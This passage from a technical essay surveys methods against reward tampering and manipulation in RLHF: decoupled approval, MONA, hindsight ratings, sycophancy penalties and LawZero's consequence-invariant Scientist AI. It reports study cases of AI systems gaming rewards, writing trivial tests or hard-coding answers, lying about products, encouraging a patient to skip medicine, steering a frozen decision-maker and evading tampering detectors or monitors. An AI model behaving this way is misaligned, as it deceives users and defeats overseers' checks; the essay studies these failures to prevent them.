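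The two actions are independent, so the tampering term splits into a product. Its last factor is zero because the probabilities add up to one. Tampering therefore adds noise to the updates but doesn't push the policy in any direction. In ordinary training, $a$ and $k$ are the same action, so the term doesn't split and training reinforces whatever raises $c$.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The room stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push.

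| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-horizon training on approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on a reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the short horizon and the approval signal, and decoupling removed most of the remaining problem. The approval came from a pretrained network, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would rate actions they haven't seen carried out.

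The derivation assumes that tampering raises the rating of every query by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the rating only when the query is about themselves. Persuasive text does this too. Suppose a chatbot's flattering reply improves a user's mood, which adds 0.2 to their next rating. If the user then rates a separately drawn reply, every candidate gets the same average bonus, so the better mood gives flattery no advantage. But the user still has to read the reply they rate. If they read the false claim that a program passes every case, they believe it and rate it 0.6 higher, whichever reply the chatbot sent first. The amount added now depends on $k$, so the term no longer splits, and training reinforces the false claim as before.

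A supervisor can judge a description of a robot pushing a block without the robot actually pushing it. But a text response has its effect when the supervisor reads it. In a standard RLHF run, nothing else happens to the response, so there is no separate action to decouple from the rating.

### Approval one step at a time

*MONA*, from Google DeepMind, takes its name from "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of crediting an action with all the rewards that follow it, MONA credits it only with

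$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see in advance.

In one of the paper's experiments, a Gemini 1.5 model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which was scored with those test cases. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so that poor code would pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's later score. The model didn't learn to write easy tests for that purpose, and its code did better on the held-back tests. The researchers had told the model to begin as a bad programmer, so the experiment shows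 that the problem can arise but not how common it is.

MONA doesn't fix problems that arise within a single step. In the same experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test case and returned the expected output. The paper says MONA can't fix sycophancy either, because choosing an agreeable reply takes only one step. It recommends making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately.

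Single-response RLHF already has a horizon of one step and a rater who considers how useful the answer will be, so MONA would change almost nothing. It would affect training on whole conversations, such as the one in which Williams and colleagues' model encouraged a simulated transplant patient to skip a dose of medicine. Under MONA, that reply would be rewarded only for the approval it received at the time, not for the patient's later ratings. A doctor might rate the reply low, but a patient who wanted encouragement might rate it high.

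Much therefore depends on the source of the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied this in a small grid world from the original paper, where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the original results, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with trained classifiers. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure may be due more to short training than to learned approval.

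Even with good approval, an agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan if the overseer fails to see the plan's value in advance. For this reason, the paper recommends that developers of current systems monitor for cheating first, and presents MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't follow.

### Rating after the consequences

Raters often judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so a response can earn a high rating by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing the evaluator what happened next and only then asking for the rating. They compare two values of an interaction:

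$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution. $U(s,z)$ is how well things turn out for the user, given what they go on to do. Foresight averages $U$ over the user's own belief $b$, which the response may have changed. Hindsight averages it over the predictions $P$ of a world model, a separate model that simulates outcomes. The world model may make mistakes, but it isn't given the conversation, so a misleading response can't change what it predicts about the television.

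In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shoppers had to ask. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper product also had the feature. A larger language model simulated both the evaluators and the outcomes. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the shoppers' true scores fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to say that products had 8K resolution when none did. Training on hindsight ratings raised both measures.

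Liang and colleagues then tested the trained models on 200 people recruited online, assigning 100 to each model. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
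| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first two rows give a direct estimate of the gap between an actual rating and an informed one, which is 1.09 points for the model trained on immediate ratings and −0.02 for the other. Before the outcome, people rated the two models almost equally, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

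The training used simulated evaluators, and the task's outcomes are unusually easy to simulate. Ratings given in hindsight can also reflect only the outcomes people see. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a purchase would not have found out. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant similarly learned to discourage users from booking at all.

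*MONA* raises a more basic objection, that ratings based on outcomes bring back the incentive to steer those outcomes. In another of its tests, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a second step accepted or rejected them. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision. When the approval for each rewrite came from running a frozen decision-maker and checking the result, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, which could steer the decision-maker even though it was frozen.

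In Liang and colleagues' set-up, the user is the decision-maker. Their formula has the same loophole, since the user's state of mind $z$ drops out of the belief about the world but stays in $U(s,z)$, which covers what the user does next. A chatbot trained this way has no reason to lie about a television's resolution, but it may still gain by steering people towards choices whose visible results look good. For one shopping decision, this seems a small drawback given the improvement in the table. The objection matters more for an agent that takes hundreds of steps towards a result, because nobody may be able to tell how it got there.

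### A penalty for agreement

Instead of changing how people give ratings, developers can correct the reward afterwards. Shapira and colleagues propose this for sycophancy. On prompts where the user has stated or implied a false belief, training would use

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y)$$

where $A(x,y)$ is 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

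$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, as in the amplification theorem. The term $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting ones. This penalty produces the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among those that agree no more often than the base policy.

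In the muscle example, every agreeing response scored 0.5 above every correction. The ratio $m_1/m_0$ is then $e^{0.5\beta}$, so $\lambda^*$ is 0.5 whatever the pressure. Training with the penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by

$$e^{\beta(0.5 - 0.5)} = 1$$

and the rate stays at the base policy's 30% instead of rising to 76% at a $\beta$ of 4. A penalty that is slightly too small does much worse under strong pressure. With a penalty of 0.4, agreement rises to 39% at a $\beta$ of 4 and to 54% at a $\beta$ of 10.

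The right penalty can differ from the gap in average reward. In the earlier case where one correction in ten was unusually clear and scored 5, agreeing responses averaged 0.5 more than corrections. The formula gives a penalty of 0.37 at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and no penalty at a $\beta$ of 1, where training already reduces agreement. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation in practice, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

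The penalty changes how ratings are converted into reward, so it applies whether a rating reflects politeness, shared error or persuasion. But it doesn't affect other misleading responses. The false claim about the program repair would keep its full reward because it doesn't match any of the user's beliefs.

The penalty also needs a detector that can tell when a response agrees, and a way to know that the user's belief is false. A response can agree implicitly, for instance by leaving something out. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing response in ten. Those responses make up 3% of the base policy's output and keep their advantage of 0.5. Total agreement rises to 41% at a $\beta$ of 4. At a $\beta$ of 10 it rises to 87%, and the detector misses almost all of it. Something similar happened in Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting room. The detector had caught almost every episode of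 an earlier agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) provides evidence that a penalty works in practice. The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. Papadatos and Freedman subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 samples, to choose a model's feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Taking more samples made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less under the penalised reward. The test was fairly easy to pass, because best-of-N sampling doesn't train the policy and so gives it little opportunity to find responses that evade the probe. Papadatos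 and Freedman also warn that probes can be brittle.

### Giving raters better evidence

A rater who can check a claim doesn't have to rely on the response to decide what to believe. Giving raters better evidence therefore makes their beliefs depend less on the response, without removing the reward for correct information.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested combining human and AI judgments of whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, and the AI 60.5%. Using the human vote for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%, which implies that they judged about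 85% of the 280 sentences correctly.

When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence alongside search results and quotations, people relied on it too much and accepted its mistakes. Search results and quotations alone didn't have this effect. The assistant's explanation is itself a persuasive text, so it can mislead a rater just as the response they are checking can. As raters gained experience, evidence alone eventually stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance began to do harm.

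Jain and colleagues describe mixed results for other kinds of help. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, has helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

Better evidence can change what training rewards without making raters perfect. If it cut the share of raters who chose the false claim over the honest warning from 60% to 45%, training would divide the claim's odds by about 7 instead of multiplying them by 58. But on questions where most raters are still wrong after seeing the evidence, training would continue to amplify their mistake. Jain and colleagues measured the accuracy of ratings but didn't train a model on them, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn to produce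 errors that the evidence fails to expose.

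## Training towards a target that outputs cannot change

Even with better evidence, hindsight ratings and penalties, a response's reward can still depend on how somebody reacts to it. A more radical option is to train the model without ratings, towards a target that is fixed before it answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a system called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build it.

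The central part is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and outputs a probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it outputs 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The Predictor doesn't chat or write essays, so it can't simply replace a model trained with RLHF.

### The posterior target

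In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* gives the probabilities before any evidence comes in, and a *posterior* gives the probabilities in light of the evidence. The Predictor's target is a posterior:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n) = \frac{P_0(x, y, D_n)}{P_0(x, D_n)}$$

Here $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ observations. $P_0$ is a broad prior over ways the world might work, such as one that favours causal laws with short descriptions. Once developers have chosen the prior and the dataset, the right-hand side is a fixed number for every question and does not include the Predictor's own answer, $Q(y \mid x)$. Training minimises an objective $J(Q)$ that is zero if $Q$ equals $P_n$ on every question and positive otherwise.

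Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so training can only approximate it. The posterior may also be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is poor. Bengio and colleagues call it honest in the narrower sense that its answers don't depend on the effects those answers will have.

A reward model fitted to a fixed dataset still reproduces its raters' errors, so a fixed target isn't enough to make a model truthful. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to rewrite the training data so that most text records only who said what, and when, which they call contextualization. The main exceptions are direct measurements, program outputs and proven results.

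Of the 100 raters who compared a false claim that a program passes every case with an honest warning, 60 chose the claim, and the dataset would record this. The claim itself would be a separate statement, whose probability the Predictor has to infer. The Predictor might give a 60% chance that the next rater chooses the claim and a 10% chance that the claim is true. If $J$ used the KL divergence, answering 90% instead of 10% to the question about truth would add 1.76 to the loss on that question, however many people would believe the answer.

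### No signal from consequences

A training process is consequence-invariant if it never favours a model for what its deployed outputs would cause. Bengio and colleagues give an informal and a formal version of this requirement. In the informal version, the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing between checkpoints must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of deploying its answers.

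The wording excludes training on predicted or desired consequences, as well as on feedback from live users. A developer who replaced the users with a simulator would still be training on predicted consequences. Training on desired consequences would include giving extra reward for forecasts that calm financial markets.

To illustrate the problem, LawZero describes a footballer who plays for Brazil and also has to forecast how Brazil will do at the World Cup. He can forecast a defeat and then lose on purpose. If he were graded only on how well he explained matches already played, losing on purpose would gain him nothing.

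Under this requirement, the Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers can train it to estimate how likely a harmful outcome is, as long as they don't prefer one Predictor to another because it makes that outcome more or less likely.

### Relabelling the future

The formal version expresses indifference to the future as a symmetry. Suppose someone will toss a coin tomorrow, and neither the prior nor the data favour heads or tails. If we swapped the two labels, every probability would stay the same, so a Predictor that is indifferent to how the coin lands should give the same answers after the swap.

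Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling, meaning a one-to-one map from possible worlds to possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every prior probability. Write $\sigma y$ for the statement that $y$ becomes. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

$$Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

For the coin, this makes the probabilities of heads and tails equal, so both are 0.5. If past tosses showed that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, swapping the labels would change the probabilities, so the condition would not require equal answers.

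The posterior satisfies the condition. The data lie in the past, so a relabelling leaves $D_n$ unchanged, and it preserves the prior probability of everything else. Therefore

$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma x, \sigma y, D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x, D_n)} = \frac{P_0(x, y, D_n)}{P_0(x, D_n)} = P_n(y \mid x)$$

A Predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would also satisfy the condition, so the condition doesn't guarantee accuracy. Bengio and colleagues apply it to the objective, requiring that $J(\sigma Q) = J(Q)$, and to the updates, which must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. They don't require the Predictor itself to satisfy it throughout training, because a network with random starting parameters almost certainly won't.

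They also argue that the formal version rules out typical violations of the informal one. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but using one makes heads more likely and using the other makes tails more likely. If an objective ranks the first higher because it makes heads more likely, swapping the labels would reverse the ranking, so the objective isn't invariant. The exact relation between the two versions is still open.

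### A forecast that moves a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal condition with a point on a number line that moves one step up or down at a time. Before each step, the Predictor publishes the probability of a step up. The point then moves up with that probability, except that the chance can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4.

Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore accurate, so a Predictor can steer the point by choosing among them. To keep the point near +10, it could forecast 3/4 whenever the point is below +10, 1/4 whenever it is above, and 1/2 at +10. In the long run, the point would spend about 78% of its time within one step of +10.

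The formal condition excludes this strategy. Swapping up and down everywhere, including in the forecasts, preserves the prior if the prior treats a published forecast of $q$ and one of $1-q$ as equally likely. Let $b(z)$ be the forecast at position $z$ minus 1/2, so that a positive value pushes the point up. Invariance then requires

$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

At +5, the steering Predictor pushes the point up with $b = 1/4$. An invariant Predictor that did the same would have to push down just as hard at −5, away from +10, so it can't drive the point towards +10 from both +5 and −5.

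Bengio and colleagues point out that a target at zero is not protected in this example, because the mirror image of zero is zero. A Predictor that forecasts 1/4 above zero and 3/4 below it satisfies the equation and keeps the point near zero just as effectively. They show that this gap closes if the line is bent into a ring and the starting point is shifted at random after deployment, because no position is then special.

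The other limit is that the protection's strength depends on how many relabellings turn the outcome into a different one that the Predictor's questions can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. It could matter a great deal outside toy examples. It isn't obvious what other outcome a relabelling would turn a bank's failure into, for instance, so it is unclear how far the condition would stop a Predictor from steering towards that failure.

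### Does RLHF break the rule?

According to Bengio and colleagues, methods such as RLHF "explicitly reward outputs for their downstream effects on evaluator preferences". This is literally true when users rate a response they have just read. It is less obvious when a frozen reward model scores the response, because nobody reads it during training and so it has no effect on anyone's preferences.

A frozen reward model's score is still a forecast of a rater's reaction, and training makes a response more likely because that forecast is favourable. RLHF with a frozen reward model therefore breaks the informal requirement, because the requirement includes the word "predicted". Bengio's description in his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* fits this case better. He writes that alignment training rewards behaviour that raters approve of or that would score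 highly with AI systems trained to predict those raters.

One could object that a frozen reward model is only a fixed function of the text, like a spell checker. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions directly, as when a model learns to imitate people. It treats rewards learned through RLHF as scoring outcomes. This fits an agent whose reward depends on what happens to a company's software, but in single-response RLHF the reward model scores only the action, which is the text itself.

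The source of the score matters more here than its inputs. A spelling checker would score misspellings the same way even if readers loved them, but a reward model fitted to those readers would not. So the objection doesn't show that RLHF avoids the problem, although it explains why the label is disputable.

Consequence-invariance is stricter than requiring that a model have no incentive to influence its evaluators, so training can violate it without creating that incentive. For example, a policy trained on a frozen reward model can exploit that model but cannot change it. Consequence-invariance also excludes training that copies whatever influenced raters in the past, which is how false claims from March became more common in May.

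DPO is a harder case. Its loss depends only on stored choices and nobody scores the new model's outputs, so in that respect it resembles the Predictor's training. But the two use the record that 60 raters chose the false claim differently. The Predictor's training uses it as evidence about the raters and the program, while DPO uses it to train the model to write such claims more often. The formal condition can't resolve this case, because Bengio and colleagues define it for models that assign probabilities to statements, not for models that write text.

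### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

People will read the Predictor's answers and act on them, so its forecasts can change the events they describe. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating a published forecast as an intervention, in the same sense as the $\text{do}(y)$ notation used earlier for outputs. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, developers would not ask simply for the chance of a run. They would ask for

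$$Q\big(\text{run} \mid x, \text{do}(\tilde Q = q)\big)$$

where $\tilde Q$ is the published forecast and $q$ is a value such as 10% or 90%. Each of these questions has its own fixed posterior answer. The Predictor can't improve its score on any of them by moving the event, because the question already specifies what the newspaper prints.

Training must also let no signal flow back through the published forecast into the Predictor. One construction that Bengio and colleagues suggest splits the objective in two:

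$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D_n) + J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}}; \text{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big)$$

$J_{\text{past}}$ fits beliefs about the causes behind the data, and $J_{\text{future}}$ extends those beliefs to future events. The stop-gradient, $\text{sg}$, prevents losses on future events from changing the beliefs about causes. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out whether this construction meets the formal condition.

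A separate program, the scaffold, uses the Predictor's answers for different values of $q$ to find a self-consistent forecast to publish. In the charity example, only 50% is self-consistent. If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. For the event that happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%, the scaffold would then publish 50%, and the event would not happen.

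When several forecasts are self-consistent, as 10%, 60% and 90% were for the bank, choosing between them means choosing what happens. Bengio and colleagues require explicit criteria that people can audit, and allow the scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which here is presumably 10%. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an earlier overview from LawZero, instead suggests making the choice in a way that is "blind to the consequences", for instance by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the newspaper would print 60%, and a run would be six times as likely as with a forecast of 10%.

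In this case, the rule that ignores consequences therefore leads to the worse outcome. The Predictor still steers without an incentive to do so, but a rule that people can read and debate now determines how. That is an advantage over an incentive hidden in a network's parameters.

This approach depends on accurate answers to the hypothetical questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem. Past data rarely show what would have happened if a newspaper had printed a different number. Bengio and colleagues propose setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset.

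### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An older design gets rid of the same incentive by hiding some of the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, meaning an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Now and then, at random, their set-up keeps the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time people read the answer, and the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens next. The reward is

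$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity in question and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. $I_E$ equals one in an erasure and zero otherwise.

The oracle is never rewarded for an answer that someone reads, so it does best by reporting $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value it expects if nobody sees its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram where the actual state of the world no longer has a path to the oracle's reward. The guarantee assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring.

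The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was erased, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When the forecast was public, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle forecast 6, publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. To be correct once public, the forecast would have had to be 10.5. The oracle's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on public ones.

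This can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies, such as a flood warning that leads a town to build a wall. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so nobody has to hide real answers.

The oracle can answer only questions whose answers someone can check during an erasure. For example, people can ask whether a treatment works only if doctors are willing to test it without seeing the oracle's answer. People also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

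RLHF poses the same problem here as it does for decoupled approval, because a rater has to read a response to judge it. Developers could test a program instead of showing it to raters, but then they would no longer be training on ratings. An essay often has no outcome other than its readers' reactions.

Scientist AI needs no erasures and can answer questions about what happens after people read a forecast. But the Predictor has to infer from older data how people will react, while the oracle learns from what happened after its answers.

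### Later datasets and later versions

The target stays fixed only during one training run. If people act on the Predictor's forecasts, the next dataset will describe a world those forecasts helped shape. Bengio and colleagues accept this and allow developers to record such effects as ordinary observations for a later run. They argue that the current run gives no reward for manipulating data collected afterwards.

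That answers the worry about incentives within a training run, but errors could still build up across training runs. Suppose a forecast of 90% sets off a bank run. The next Predictor might learn that banks of this kind are fragile and forecast 90% for another one. Recording the published forecast along with the bank run would help, since the Predictor could then attribute the bank run partly to the forecast.

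Choosing between versions of a model could also restore the missing signal, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The informal requirement therefore covers checkpoint selection. Developers may compare checkpoints only on measures derived from the fixed dataset, not on how accurate their forecasts proved after release.

Developers would find it hard to follow this rule strictly for long. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update because of what it did to users, and any responsible developer would do the same with a harmful Predictor. If the developer then tried again with different settings, it would be selecting by realised consequences. One such choice adds little pressure. If each of ten versions has the same small chance of being dangerous, picking one of them by any rule can raise that chance at most tenfold. Over many generations, though, these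 factors can multiply.

### Could an accurate predictor still have goals?

A different objection is that the network may learn to choose its outputs for their results, whatever the training signal. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, which is not about the 2026 paper, responds to the claim that developers merely fit predictors to past observations. It argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs in this way, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

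Consequence-invariance doesn't exclude this, so Bengio and colleagues add a separate argument. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, raises the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. They prove that

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss among networks with random starting parameters. The proof assumes a limit, $C$, on how much training can increase that share. The bound is useful only if both numbers are small enough.

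The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one illustration, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot, and harm occurs only if it misses the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a one in 100 chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the intuition depends heavily on that assumption. One learned habit can produce thousands of errors together, just as a single tendency to agree with users affects answers to unrelated prompts. If one network in a million habitually underrated the danger of encouraging messages, the relevant figure would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous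 Predictors at one level of loss would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

### Requirements without a trained Predictor

The formal condition is also hard to check. Bengio and colleagues concede that testing a finished system's answers could hardly certify that the condition holds, because showing a violation requires finding a relabelling that affects the relevant events. They hope instead to design an objective that satisfies the condition by construction.

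So far they have specified much of the system by what it must achieve. They give no complete algorithm for contextualization, and their argument that the rewritten data would preserve the abilities of ordinary language models is untested. The Predictor would also start from random parameters instead of an existing language model, which makes a full-scale trial expensive. Lu and Bengio (2026) call Scientist AI a set of "design requirements" in *AI Safety*. None of the papers listed on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 reports a trained Predictor, although the list is incomplete. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article from the same month, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

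The first use of Predictors would be to monitor other AI systems and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm. Those systems could still be trained with RLHF and have whatever incentives it gave them. For example, a Predictor might catch the advice to a transplant patient to skip a dose without changing the ratings that rewarded such advice. If developers then trained the assistant to get past the Predictor, the Predictor's probabilities would become part of the assistant's reward, and the assistant could learn to exploit errors in them. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to the Predictor itself and leave the safety of agents built around it to future work.
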